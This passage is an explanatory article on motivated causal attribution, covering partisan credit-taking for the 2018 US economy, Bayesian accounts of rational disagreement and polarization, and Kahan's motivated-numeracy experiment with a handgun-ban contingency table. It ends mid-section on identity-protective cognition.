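# Motivated causal attribution: why people credit policies they favour and blame policies they dislike when shown the same data

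## What motivated causal attribution is

Causal attribution is a judgment about what produced an outcome and how much each factor contributed. It is motivated when a person's wish for a particular answer to be true affects how they gather, read or weigh the evidence. Psychologists and political scientists have studied it mostly in politics, where people tend to credit the policies and parties they favour for good results and blame the ones they dislike for bad results, even when everyone sees the same figures.

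The US economy in September 2018 provides an example. Unemployment stood at 3.9 per cent, and employers had added 201,000 jobs the month before. Barack Obama, who had left office twenty months earlier, asked supporters to "remember when this recovery started", which was during his presidency. A few days later Kevin Hassett, who chaired Donald Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, said historians would accept that "there was an inflection at the election of Donald Trump", meaning that many economic measures began to rise after it. In *Politically Motivated Causal Evaluations of Economic Performance*, the psychologists Caddick and Rottman (2019) quoted both men as an example of politicians competing for credit for the same outcome, then showed economic graphs to liberals and conservatives.

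On the broad measures Obama had the better case. Employers added 3.6 million jobs in Trump's first 19 months and 3.9 million in the 19 months before, according to MPR News' *Fact check* (2018), and a graph of jobs, unemployment or wages has no visible bend at the change of president. Hassett instead chose jobs in goods-producing industries, business investment and the optimism of small-business owners, which all picked up around or after the election, though goods-producing industries employ less than 14 per cent of American workers. The Associated Press reporter Rugaber (2018) pointed out in *AP fact check* that Hassett's presentation left out total job creation and GDP. Both men could therefore cite true but slightly different numbers, so anyone who wants to study attribution by itself has to give everyone identical data.

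### Where the disagreement can start

People can disagree about how to read the numbers. To judge whether job growth sped up after January 2017, someone has to compare 3.6 million with 3.9 million, and they can get it wrong through haste, weak arithmetic, or stopping at the first impression they like. Experiments with a contingency table mainly test this step. The table has two rows and two columns, and shows the number of good and bad outcomes with and without the supposed cause. For example, it might show how many cities had rising or falling crime among those that banned handguns and those that did not. The counts have a correct reading, so a researcher can score the answers.

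Two people who read the numbers correctly can still disagree about whether an association is causal. They may agree that business investment rose after the 2016 election but disagree about whether Trump's tax cuts raised it. Experiments with trend lines and sequences of events mostly test this causal inference. It is hard to separate fully from reading the numbers, because a participant who rates a president's influence on a trend has to judge both the slope and its cause.

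People then divide credit and blame among several causes. A Democrat and a Republican may agree that the economy grew and that government helped, yet split the credit differently between the president, his predecessor, Congress and the central bank. Political scientists call it selective attribution when people agree on the outcome but assign credit or blame for it along party lines. Graham and Singh, in *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, studied it in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States. To separate this step from the earlier ones, Tilley and Hobolt, in *Is the Government to Blame?*, designed an experiment to test whether party loyalty changes what voters think of a government's performance or whom they hold responsible for it. Surveys that follow the same voters through changes of government also provide evidence on how people divide credit and blame.

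These distinctions affect how much anyone can conclude from a gap between partisans. Misreading a table is an error, but when people disagree over how to divide the credit for an outcome, there is usually no established correct answer. Researchers can then measure how far apart the two sides are, but not how far either is from the truth, and one side may be right.

### Loyalty to a party and liking for a policy

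Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which most later work builds on, defines a motive broadly as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of reasoning. In political attribution, this covers at least two different wishes. A partisan motive is loyalty to a group. For example, a Republican wants the economy to have done well because of a Republican president. A preference-based motive concerns the policy itself, so someone who likes tax cuts wants them to have worked, whoever signed them.

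Party loyalty and policy preference usually lead people to the same attribution, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The effects differ when a party adopts a policy its own supporters dislike. For example, a Democrat who opposes tariffs might learn that employment rose after a Democratic president imposed them. Her loyalty would incline her to credit the tariffs, but her view of trade would incline her to look for another explanation. If the next president were a Republican who kept the tariffs, her loyalty should make her readier to blame them for bad news, whereas her dislike of tariffs would have that effect under either president.

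Researchers disagree about whether to measure people's attitudes to a specific policy or the identity behind them. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the arguments for each, calling views on a single policy "surface attitudes" and the underlying identity or worldview, such as being a liberal, "attitude roots". The argument for studying roots is that a single identity explains bias across seemingly unrelated topics such as gun control, capital punishment and climate policy. But people do not always share their group's views. Some conservatives strongly support climate policies, so their political orientation is a poor guide to what they hope the evidence will show. A study that sorts people only by party therefore confuses party loyalty with policy preference and assigns some participants the wrong motive. Asking about the policy directly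 avoids that mistake, but it doesn't show whether people adopted the attitude from their party in the first place.

Material interest may also motivate these judgments. Someone whose own taxes were cut has a reason, unrelated to party, to hope the cut did some good. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss the view that even such interests matter only to the extent that they affect a person's sense of identity, but they consider the question unsettled.

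These wishes differ from prior beliefs, which are what a person thought likely before seeing the data. Someone can expect a rise in the minimum wage to reduce employment and hope that it will not. But hopes and expectations usually match, which is the main obstacle to showing that a motive influenced someone's judgment.

### Why public data leave the cause open

If public figures settled causal questions, a wish would have little to work on. They rarely do, and the statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the reason an exact form. Take a unit u, which might be a patient, a school or a country, and two conditions it could undergo, a treatment t and a control c. Let Y(u, t) be the outcome that u would have under the treatment and Y(u, c) the outcome it would have under the control. The causal effect of t on u is the difference between them:

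Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, but people arguing over credit tend not to specify one. Hassett and Obama argued about the effect of Trump's policies without naming the alternative, which might have been a continuation of Obama's policies, a Hillary Clinton presidency, or a Republican president who never cut taxes.

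Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Austan Goolsbee, who had held Hassett's job under Obama, made this assumption when he called the Trump economy "a continuation of a steady trend". A defender of Trump could answer that a recovery already many years old was due to slow down, so keeping the trend going was itself an achievement. A graph of the actual economy can't refute that answer, because it doesn't show what would have happened without Trump's policies.

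The other way is to average over many units, as a medical trial does, but there are few presidencies to average over. In *Presidents and the U.S. Economy*, Blinder and Watson (2016) compared the 16 complete presidential terms between 1949 and 2013. GDP grew by 4.33 per cent a year under Democrats and 2.54 per cent under Republicans, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Why does the economy do better* (2016). When Blinder and Watson shuffled the party labels across the terms, which allows more than 11,000 arrangements, a gap that large appeared only about 1 per cent of the time. They found that neither fiscal nor monetary policy explained the gap. More favourable oil prices, faster productivity growth and a better international environment explained much of it, and as much as 45 per cent remained unexplained. The strong association between party and growth therefore passed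 a test against chance but gave little support to the claim that Democratic economic policy was responsible.

One reason an association can mislead is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose that cities ban handguns mostly when crime is already climbing. Crime may then go on rising in the cities with bans for the same reasons that led to the bans, and a table of results will make the policy look harmful even if it helped. Presidents face something similar. Voters tend to remove the governing party when the economy is weak, and weak economies often recover, so a new president may inherit a rebound that would have come under anyone. (Blinder and Watson checked for this kind of effect and ruled it out as the source of the Democratic advantage, which does not make it harmless in a single case.)

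Other causes happen to coincide with a policy. Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to roughly $30 in early 2016, then recovered to $67, and as it rose, energy companies resumed buying rigs and heavy machinery. Rugaber attributed about 40 per cent of the growth in business investment in the spring quarter of 2018 to oil and gas. The oil price did not put Trump in office, so it is not a confounder in the strict sense, but it has the same effect on someone looking at Hassett's investment chart, because the election and the oil recovery happened at almost the same time.

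Several actors also influence any national outcome. A president can propose taxes, change regulations and appoint the head of the Federal Reserve, but Congress writes the laws, the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, and much of the rest depends on events abroad. There may not even be a correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a drilling company buys a rig only if oil is expensive and the tax cut has passed. If either condition is missing, it doesn't buy the rig, so there is as good a case for giving all the credit to the tax cut as to the oil price. Tromborg (2022), in *Can responsibility attributions be sensible in the presence of partisan‐motivated reasoning?*, similarly argues that nobody can know how much responsibility governments and oppositions each bear, and that this leaves room for partisan reasoning.

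### From attribution theory to Kunda

Psychologists studied how people explain outcomes well before they studied voters. Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book founded attribution theory, described ordinary people as looking for the source of an action either in the person or in the situation. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed something close to a rule, that people pick the factor that varies along with the outcome. Macmillan's *Social Cognition*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a friend who is struggling in calculus. An observer would blame the friend if the friend struggles in many courses and other students find calculus easy, but would blame calculus if most of the class is struggling, including people who do well elsewhere. Kelley's observer compares cases with and without the suspected cause, which is the same comparison needed to read a contingency table.

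Actual observers were less even-handed, particularly about themselves. People take credit for their successes and, to a lesser extent, deny responsibility for their failures. Many early researchers assumed that this self-serving attribution came from a wish to think well of oneself. In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross challenged that assumption, arguing that someone who usually succeeds expects to succeed, so he can reasonably look for an unusual cause when he fails, even if he isn't trying to protect his self-esteem. Since both accounts could fit almost any result, some theorists concluded that attribution experiments would never decide between them.

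Thomas Pettigrew extended the idea from individuals to groups in 1979, calling it the "ultimate attribution error". Writing about prejudice, he argued that people put a disliked group member's bad acts down to character, but explain good acts by treating the person as an exception or by pointing to luck or special advantage, unusual effort, or the situation. A Republican who attributed Obama's recovery to the Federal Reserve, or a Democrat who attributed Trump's investment boom to oil, would be doing something similar, though either could also be right. Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found only limited support for the theory, although people did tend to explain away the other group's successes. Miller and Ross's objection also applies to group-serving attribution, because partisans have different expectations as well as different loyalties. Caddick and Rottman concede that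 their own results cannot separate the two.

In 1990 Kunda asked how a motive could affect a conclusion. She distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to reach the correct conclusion, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular one. She argued that both work by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they consider most appropriate. When experimenters told participants they would have to justify their judgments to others, the participants reasoned in more complex ways and several familiar biases weakened, though in Philip Tetlock's studies this happened only if they were told before they saw the information. People with a directional goal favour the beliefs and rules most likely to yield the answer they want. They search memory selectively, and they may construct new theories to fill the gaps, as Kunda had argued in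 1987. A person can have both goals at once.

Kunda also held that people cannot believe something merely because they want to. They try to build a justification that would "persuade a dispassionate observer", and if they cannot, they give up the conclusion, however reluctantly. Some of her evidence came from work on self-image in which Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led extraverts and introverts to think that either extraversion or introversion brought success. Both groups shifted their descriptions of themselves towards the desirable trait, but the extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In Kunda's view, people feel objective throughout and do not notice that they are selecting support for the conclusion they want, so asking them whether they were biased is not much help.

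This account fits the 2018 dispute rather well. Hassett supported his claim of a turning point with charts of data series that had one. A defender of Trump who had only the total number of jobs to point to would have had a harder time. The account also implies that motives should matter most where the evidence is ambiguous, and Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning does seem especially common there. The bias Tromborg found was limited, even on a question as open as who is responsible for the economy. In surveys he ran in Denmark and Britain in 2019, party identification influenced voters' answers, yet government supporters still held the governing parties more responsible than the opposition when they thought the economy was doing badly.

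## Four explanations, and when disagreement is reasonable

Suppose a thousand people look at the same table of crime figures from cities with and without a handgun ban, and 70 per cent of Democrats but only 40 per cent of Republicans conclude that the bans worked. Wishful thinking may explain the 30-point gap, but there are three other possible explanations, and several can apply to the same person.

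People with a directional motive want the bans to have worked, or to have failed, and read the figures accordingly. Different prior beliefs can also produce disagreement, without any such wish. Republicans may have thought, before they saw the table, that a ban was unlikely to reduce crime, so the same table leaves them less convinced. Beliefs about sources also matter. Druckman and McGrath (2018) suggest that Democrats and Republicans may be divided on climate change because they differ over what counts as credible information, which need not involve a motive. Under expressive responding, people give the answer that signals loyalty to their side without believing it. And some people get the answer wrong because their arithmetic is weak or they didn't try very hard.

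Unlike the other explanations, error doesn't produce a partisan gap on its own. If Democrats and Republicans misread the table equally often and in the same way, their answers will be equally bad. But someone who hasn't worked out the figures still has to answer, and may go with what they already expected or hoped. When that happens, the answers split by party even though the carelessness has nothing to do with politics.

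### What each explanation predicts

Researchers try to tell these explanations apart by comparing people of different ability, paying for correct answers, presenting the same numbers as data on a topic nobody cares about, or studying people without strong views. The explanations make roughly these predictions.

| Explanation | People who are better with numbers | Payment for correct answers | Same numbers, non-political topic | People without strong views |
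|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional motive | Gap remains, and may widen | Gap shrinks if money strengthens the wish to be accurate | Gap disappears | Little or no gap |
| Different prior beliefs | They agree on what the figures show but may still disagree about the cause | No change, since people already give their best guess | Gap disappears, unless people have expectations about the new topic too | Small gap, if their expectations are also weak |
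| Expressive responding | No clear prediction | Gap shrinks | Gap disappears | No gap |
| Error or limited effort | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, if the trouble was effort and not skill | As many errors as before | As many errors as partisans make |

The prediction about ability is the most contentious. The motivated numeracy hypothesis predicts that people who are good with numbers will disagree more about political data, rather than agree more because they make fewer mistakes. They can do the sums when their first impression is unwelcome and skip them when it is welcome. Some evidence suggests a similar pattern with political knowledge. *Skepticism Motivated*, by the philosophers Carter and McKenna, cites work by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which participants who knew more about politics were more likely to rate arguments according to their own views, although it also cites evidence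 that experts do not do this within their own field. Even so, a gap that widens with ability would not prove a motive, since people who know more about a subject also tend to have firmer expectations about it.

Paying people for correct answers helps to identify insincere ones. Someone who honestly believes that the bans failed has no reason to change the answer for a dollar, but someone who answered only to support a party might. Money can also make people try harder, so a gap that shrinks under payment could have come from expressive responding, low effort or a motive that gave way to a stronger wish to be right.

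Changing the topic of a table helps show whether people are struggling with the arithmetic. If they misread a table about a skin cream as often as they misread the same table about handguns, politics is not what confuses them. But this comparison can't separate a motive from a prior belief, because most people have neither a stake in a fictional skin cream nor much of an expectation about it. Using people without strong views as the comparison has the same problem, since they tend to lack both the hopes and the expectations. For many designs, one can prove that a motive and a prior belief would lead to identical answers.

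### How far the same evidence should move two people

Bayes' rule states how much someone should change their mind on seeing new evidence, and so puts the prior-belief explanation in an exact form. Let H be the hypothesis that a policy works and D the data. In its odds form, the rule is:

P(H | D) / P(not H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

P(H | D) is the probability of H given D. The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds someone gave the policy before seeing the data. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data if the policy worked divided by their probability if it didn't. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds the person should hold after seeing the data. A likelihood ratio above 1 should raise confidence in the policy, one below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged.

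Suppose two readers of the same study start out 80 per cent and 20 per cent sure that the policy works, and both accept that the results are three times likelier if it works than if it doesn't. Each reader should then multiply their odds by three. The optimist's odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, a probability of about 92 per cent, and the sceptic's odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Both have become more confident that the policy works, by exactly the amount the evidence warrants, but they still disagree. A pollster who asked them for a yes or no would get the same answers as before the study, and might well accuse one of them of ignoring it.

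More evidence of the same kind would bring them closer. After a second, independent study with the same likelihood ratio, the optimist would be at about 97 per cent and the sceptic at about 69, and after a third they would be at about 99 and 87. The optimist's odds would still be 16 times the sceptic's, because each study multiplies both by three. So a gap that remains after both have seen the data, even one that closes slowly, is not by itself evidence of bias.

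The example assumes that the two readers agree on the likelihood ratio, and often they shouldn't. Suppose a city passes a new law and crime falls the next year. One reader thinks crime there was stable, so she gives a fall a 90 per cent chance if the law worked and a 30 per cent chance if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. Another reader thinks crime was falling everywhere, so he puts those chances at 95 and 90 per cent, a ratio of barely more than 1. If both began 50 per cent confident that the law worked, she should now be at 75 per cent and he should be at about 51. His small change is a reasonable response to the evidence, given what he believes about the trend.

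His belief about the trend can be wrong, and he can check it against cities that did not pass the law. Experimenters often include those cities in the table for this reason. A national fall in crime then shows up in both rows, so he can't use it to explain the difference between them, though he could still suspect a confounder.

Similar reasoning applies to hidden causes. People learn differently from good and bad outcomes, which can look like wishful thinking. Dorfman and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, argue that part of this difference comes from what people believe about hidden causes. If a hidden cause can spoil results, a rational observer should blame it for some of the bad ones and learn less from them about whatever she is judging. If it tends to produce good results, she should learn less from the good ones. In two experiments, with 80 and 255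 participants, the researchers varied the behaviour of hidden agents and found both asymmetries, as their Bayesian model predicted.

The same reasoning could apply in politics. A voter who believes that a hostile Congress sabotages her president will treat a good year as a sign of his competence and a bad year as a sign of sabotage. If she is right about Congress, her reasoning is sound. But Dorfman and colleagues controlled what the hidden agents did, whereas a voter has to judge for herself whether anyone is interfering. If she believes in sabotage only while her own party holds the presidency, a motive might explain the belief itself.

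### When the same evidence can push people apart

In all of these cases, either both readers change their beliefs in the same direction or one of them doesn't change theirs. Psychologists long considered it plainly irrational for two people to see the same data and change their beliefs in opposite directions. The standard example is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one suggesting it deters crime and one suggesting it doesn't. Afterwards the supporters believed in deterrence more strongly and the opponents believed in it less.

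Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that this conclusion was premature. In their example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and reasonably concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and reasonably concludes that Jones is.

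They then worked out when this can happen between two people who differ only in their starting beliefs and agree about how everything in a situation is connected, and how strongly. If the data depend only on whether the hypothesis is true, or on background factors that act entirely through the hypothesis, the two people must agree about whether the data support it, so they cannot rationally move in opposite directions. They can do so when some factor affects the data without acting through the hypothesis, and they hold different beliefs about that factor. In the chess game, the factor is who has the white pieces. For crime figures, it might be whether the city also hired more police that year.

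Their reanalysis of the death penalty experiment uses expert opinion as the extra factor. Alice is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the experts believe it doesn't. Bob's beliefs are the reverse, so each thinks the experts probably disagree with them. Both assume that a study has a 90 per cent chance of giving the correct answer when the experts are right, but that when the experts are wrong their own bias interferes and a study is equally likely to point either way. Two studies are therefore more likely to contradict each other if the experts are wrong. Alice thinks that if the experts are wrong, the death penalty probably deters, so the contradictory pair should raise her confidence from 80 to about 88 per cent. Bob thinks the opposite, so his belief in deterrence should fall from 20 to about 12 per cent.

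Lord, Ross and Lepper thought participants could fairly doubt the study they disagreed with, but objected to their using evidence they had already discounted to strengthen the belief that led them to discount it. Alice does more or less that while obeying Bayes' rule, provided she allows some chance that the unwelcome study was right. Her case doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities at random in sets of 20,000 trials, and pairs of simulated people diverged in between 5 and 12 per cent of trials. They claim only that the 1979 results don't rule out the possibility that participants reasoned like Alice. They also concede that their networks can't explain why, in some similar studies, only people with strong prior views diverged.

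To test whether people reason this way, they ran an experiment with 417 participants on an emotionally neutral subject. A patient had one of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. The participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the result for the less likely class named a very rare disease, so it made sense to discount that result and become more certain of the original diagnosis. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of participants in this condition became more certain, compared with 22 per cent in a control condition where the tests gave no such clue. In another condition, where becoming less certain was the correct response, 63 per cent did so, compared with 39 per cent of the control group. Participants as a group therefore tended to change their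 minds in the right direction, though many individuals did not, and some became more certain when they had no reason to.

A further experiment suggests that people may diverge less than they ought to. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the medical task in 2025 with 314 American adults. An ideal Bayesian in the condition that favours divergence would go from 65 to 83 per cent confident in the likelier class of disease. In that condition 45 per cent of participants became more confident, against 31 per cent of the control group, but the average change in confidence was no larger. The researchers compared participants' answers with models of a reasoner who keeps only a few possibilities in mind, gives them more or less weight as evidence comes in, and replaces those that fit badly. A reasoner with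 two possibilities matched the participants better than one with ten, and better than the ideal Bayesian. On average, such a reasoner tends to change their confidence less in either direction than the evidence allows.

They then tried to add a motive. Another 1,206 people read about a problem in their home state, such as lakes turning acidic, and judged which of two kinds of cause was responsible. Half were told that one kind of cause would mean a 5 per cent rise in their own tax burden. These participants said the issue affected them more, but the tax made no detectable difference to how the evidence changed their minds, and models that included a motive fitted worse than the best model without one. Participants' politics did affect their starting beliefs, as liberals and moderates tended to suspect human activity of acidifying lakes and soil before seeing any test results, while conservatives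 leaned neither way. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that motives may determine which existing information people consider relevant, rather than distort how they weigh new information. That finding is preliminary, and an imaginary tax is probably a weaker motive than party loyalty.

No set of prior beliefs makes it rational to become more confident in a claim whatever the evidence shows. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin lands on red, black or green. If a fall in crime would raise someone's confidence in a law, then learning that crime did not fall has to lower it, at least a little. A partisan who takes growth as proof that the president's policies work, and a recession as proof that the country needs more of them, makes the same mistake as the gambler.

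### Is it reasonable to check unwelcome evidence harder?

Philosophers have argued over the same death penalty experiment, but they have been more interested in how people treat the unwelcome study. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* begins with a dogmatist who reasons that since the death penalty deters murder, any evidence that it doesn't must be misleading and can be ignored. One problem with this reasoning is that his final opinion depends on the order in which he met the evidence. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, he will always side with the one he consulted first.

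Unlike dogmatists of this kind, the participants spent more time on the unwelcome study, looking for faults, and often found real ones. Kelly compares two versions of Cebes, who in Plato's dialogue listens to Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument because he doesn't believe the conclusion. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument unusually closely, and he discovers an equivocation that he would otherwise have missed. That equivocation is as good a reason for him to reject the argument as it would be for someone who had hoped to find no flaw.

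Kelly's argument is especially relevant to causal attribution. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. Someone who already believes in deterrence has an explanation and stops there. Someone who doesn't will look for others and may find a good one, such as a large city with a gang problem in the neighbouring state. How strongly a fact supports an explanation depends on which rival explanations a person knows about, so the sceptic is right to find the murder rates less convincing than the believer does. They have seen the same data, but their total evidence now differs because the sceptic has thought of an alternative. Kelly points out that scientists similarly put much more effort into results that don't fit their theory than into results that do.

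But Kelly doesn't excuse people entirely. If a friend tells you only the bad news about a man named Leopold, it is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn that your friend has been selective. Then you should adjust your opinion. Similarly, Kelly thinks that anyone who learns that people check unwelcome evidence harder should become less confident in the beliefs that are likely to have benefited.

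In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) agrees with much of this but rejects the last step. Many people know they are selective and still become more extreme, and he thinks this can be rational too. But under ordinary Bayesian reasoning, you can't expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. Your confidence today has to equal the average of the confidence levels you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is, so if you expect to be surer tomorrow, you should be surer now.

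Dorst avoids this by appealing to evidence that is hard to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a study contains a flaw, and would find a flaw half the time if there were one. A quarter of the time she finds it and becomes certain. On the ordinary account, finding nothing should always lower her confidence that there is a flaw to a third, so her average confidence stays at a half (¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½). Dorst's reader also gets a vague sense of whether something is off, without being sure how far to trust it. When she has missed a flaw, she ought to be two-thirds confident that one exists, and when there is none, one-third confident. Her average confidence then rises to about 58 per cent (¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓). Each search makes her opinions more accurate on average, but also tends to make her think worse of whichever study she chose to search.

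In one of Dorst's models, scrutinising a single study lowers a person's confidence in its conclusion only slightly, from 25 per cent to about 24 on average. But in his simulations, people who are better at finding flaws in one side's studies, and who always examine the study they expect to learn most from, end up far apart after many rounds. Over a lifetime they would have done better to check both sides equally, even though each choice was the best one available. Dorst claims only that actual political polarisation might be rational, and that it would not look very different if it were.

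This argument works better for ambiguous evidence, such as daily news stories or a long report on gun laws that involves judgements about data and method. It is a much weaker defence of someone who gets a table of four numbers wrong, since anyone can check the answer with a little division. Dorst himself holds that predictable polarisation is irrational when the evidence is unambiguous.

Carter and McKenna ask whether a belief reached through politically motivated reasoning is justified, even when it is true. They distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and properly basing the belief on those reasons. Their example is Tim, a student who grew up among people who talk sensibly about climate science. He believes that humans are warming the planet and has good evidence for it, but he accepts the evidence only because the people around him approve of it. They compare him with Rae,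 who trusts only French cartographers. She ignores three pieces of evidence in an Italian's work but accepts the same three from a Frenchman. Her reasons are good, but she didn't accept them because they were good, and Carter and McKenna conclude that neither she nor Tim is justified.

One could object that Tim is deferring to people who know more than he does, which is usually sensible. They answer that he is deferring to people who share his values, which is a poor guide to the facts. For example, they cite work by Dan Kahan and colleagues finding that people on the American left are closer to the scientific consensus on global warming but further from it on the safe burial of nuclear waste. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi raises a related worry about beliefs that other people scrutinise but that do the holder almost no harm if they are wrong. An ordinary voter's opinion about who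 deserves credit for the economy seems to be such a belief.

On this view, a Democrat who credits a Democratic president with a recovery may have the facts right and still be open to criticism, if he would have rejected the same analysis had it favoured a Republican. The worry also extends to people who have done nothing wrong, because someone who learns that motivated reasoning is common and introspection unreliable may be unable to rule out that she does it too. Carter and McKenna offer this as a challenge rather than a proof, and they admit that their examples are much simpler than how real people form opinions. The challenge is in tension with Dorst's position but doesn't flatly contradict it, since Dorst defends people who care about the truth and examine whatever they expect to teach them most, whereas Tim examines nothing.

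### What prior beliefs cannot excuse

All of these defences concern what someone should conclude about the world after seeing a study, not what the study found. For example, a table might show that crime fell in 60 of 100 cities that banned handguns (60 per cent) and in 210 of 300 cities that did not (70 per cent). The cities without a ban did better, but a supporter of bans can still reasonably think that bans help. She may suspect a confounder, regard one table as weak evidence compared with everything else she has read, or distrust whoever collected the figures. In Bayes' rule, these thoughts affect her prior odds and her likelihood ratio. They do not change which percentage is larger, so she would still be wrong to say that the cities with a ban did better in this table.

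The participants in the death penalty experiment mostly stayed on the right side of this line, doubting the unwelcome study but not misreporting it. Kelly quotes the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who says they "correctly saw hostile findings as hostile findings" and made largely appropriate criticisms.

It can be hard to tell which of the two a participant has done, because the question may be ambiguous. "Does this study show that handgun bans reduce crime?" could be a request to read the table or to judge whether the ban was the cause. Someone who has read the table correctly but suspects a confounder might give an answer that looks like a misreading. Conversely, a participant who doesn't bother to work out the percentages may answer with what she expected to find, which is a reasonable guess without the calculation. Her error favours her own side, but wanting the ban to work need not have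 caused it.

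## Experiments with a table of results

Many experiments on how people misread political data use the same four numbers. For example, the numbers might be counts of cities where crime rose and where it fell over the next year, among cities that banned carrying concealed handguns and among cities that did not.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

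Participants have to say whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise, or more likely to see it fall, than cities without one. The raw counts don't answer this, because there are far more cities in the top row than in the bottom one. The reader has to turn them into rates. Call the cells a and b in the top row, and c and d in the bottom row. ΔP (delta P) is the rate of an outcome when the supposed cause is present minus its rate when the cause is absent:

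ΔP = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (74.8 per cent) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (83.6 per cent), so ΔP is about −9 percentage points. Crime rose in most cities of both kinds, but less often in those with a ban.

Most people do something quicker. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, described two common shortcuts that both make the ban look harmful. Some people compare 223 with 75, see that crime rose in most cities with a ban, and blame the ban, but they ignore the cities without a ban, where crime rose even more often. Others compare 223 with 107 and see that crime rose in more cities with a ban than without, but they overlook that the table has more than twice as many cities with a ban. If there had been only 128 cities with a ban, and crime had risen in the same 74.8 per cent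 of them, the number would have been about 96, and comparing 96 with 107 would have given the right answer.

These shortcuts often work in everyday life. Kahan and colleagues chose the four numbers to make both fail, so anyone who gets the right answer has probably compared the rates or guessed.

The experimenters could also reverse the answer by swapping the column headings without changing the numbers. Crime then fell in 74.8 per cent of the cities with a ban and 83.6 per cent of the others, so the ban looks worse than no ban, though both shortcuts make it look good. This is an example of outcome switching, in which everyone gets the same study and the experimenter randomly varies whether its result is congenial. Half the supporters of a ban see a table that favours their side, half see one that doesn't, and the arithmetic is equally hard for both.

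### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Kahan and colleagues gave the problem to 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in the spring of 2013. Each person saw one of four versions. Two were about a new cream for skin rashes, with the columns counting patients whose rash got better or worse. The other two were about a city government's decision on whether to ban concealed handguns. The two versions on each topic were identical except that the column headings were swapped. Participants then chose between two statements, for example that cities with a ban were more likely than cities without one to have a decrease in crime, or that they were more likely to have an increase.

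The researchers combined party identification and liberal or conservative ideology into one political scale. They measured numeracy, the ability and disposition to use numbers correctly, with a set of short word problems. In a typical problem from such tests, people work out how many of 1,000 people would win a lottery prize if each had a 1 per cent chance. Participants solved an average of 3.7 problems, and those in the top tenth solved at least seven.

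Overall, 59 per cent of participants answered incorrectly, which is worse than guessing at random. The skin cream versions show how hard the task is without politics. Even in the top half of the numeracy scale, only 48 per cent answered correctly, and the share reached 75 per cent only in the top tenth. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well.

In the handgun versions, the share of correct answers among the most numerate tenth fell to 57 per cent, and politics made a large difference. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model of the answers to estimate how a fairly typical liberal Democrat and a fairly typical conservative Republican would do. At low numeracy (three word problems right), people whose side the data favoured were an estimated 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it went against, with a margin of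 error of 10 points. At high numeracy (seven right), the gap was 45 points, with a margin of 14.

The gap widened because numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was welcome. When the data showed that the ban was associated with less crime, a highly numerate liberal Democrat was 32 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than a less numerate one. When the data showed the opposite, the advantage was only 11 points, which was within the margin of error. For conservative Republicans, the advantage was 21 points when the table supported their views and 3 points when it contradicted them.

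The motivated numeracy hypothesis depends on the partisan gap being larger among highly numerate people (45 points) than among less numerate people (25 points). That 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 36. The evidence that a partisan gap exists was much stronger than the evidence that it grows with numeracy.

Kahan and colleagues had not predicted that someone with average politics and average numeracy would be 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed the ban going with more crime than when it showed the ban going with less. They suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected a handgun ban not to work. If so, an expectation shared across party lines changed how people read the table about as much as partisanship did at low numeracy. Expectations probably contribute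 to the partisan gap too.

### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan and colleagues designed the experiment to choose between two explanations of why Americans disagree about factual questions such as the effects of gun laws. According to the science comprehension thesis, people disagree because they understand evidence poorly and rely on quick impressions. If that were the only cause, people who are good with numbers should read the handgun table correctly whichever side it supports, and the partisan gap should shrink as numeracy rises.

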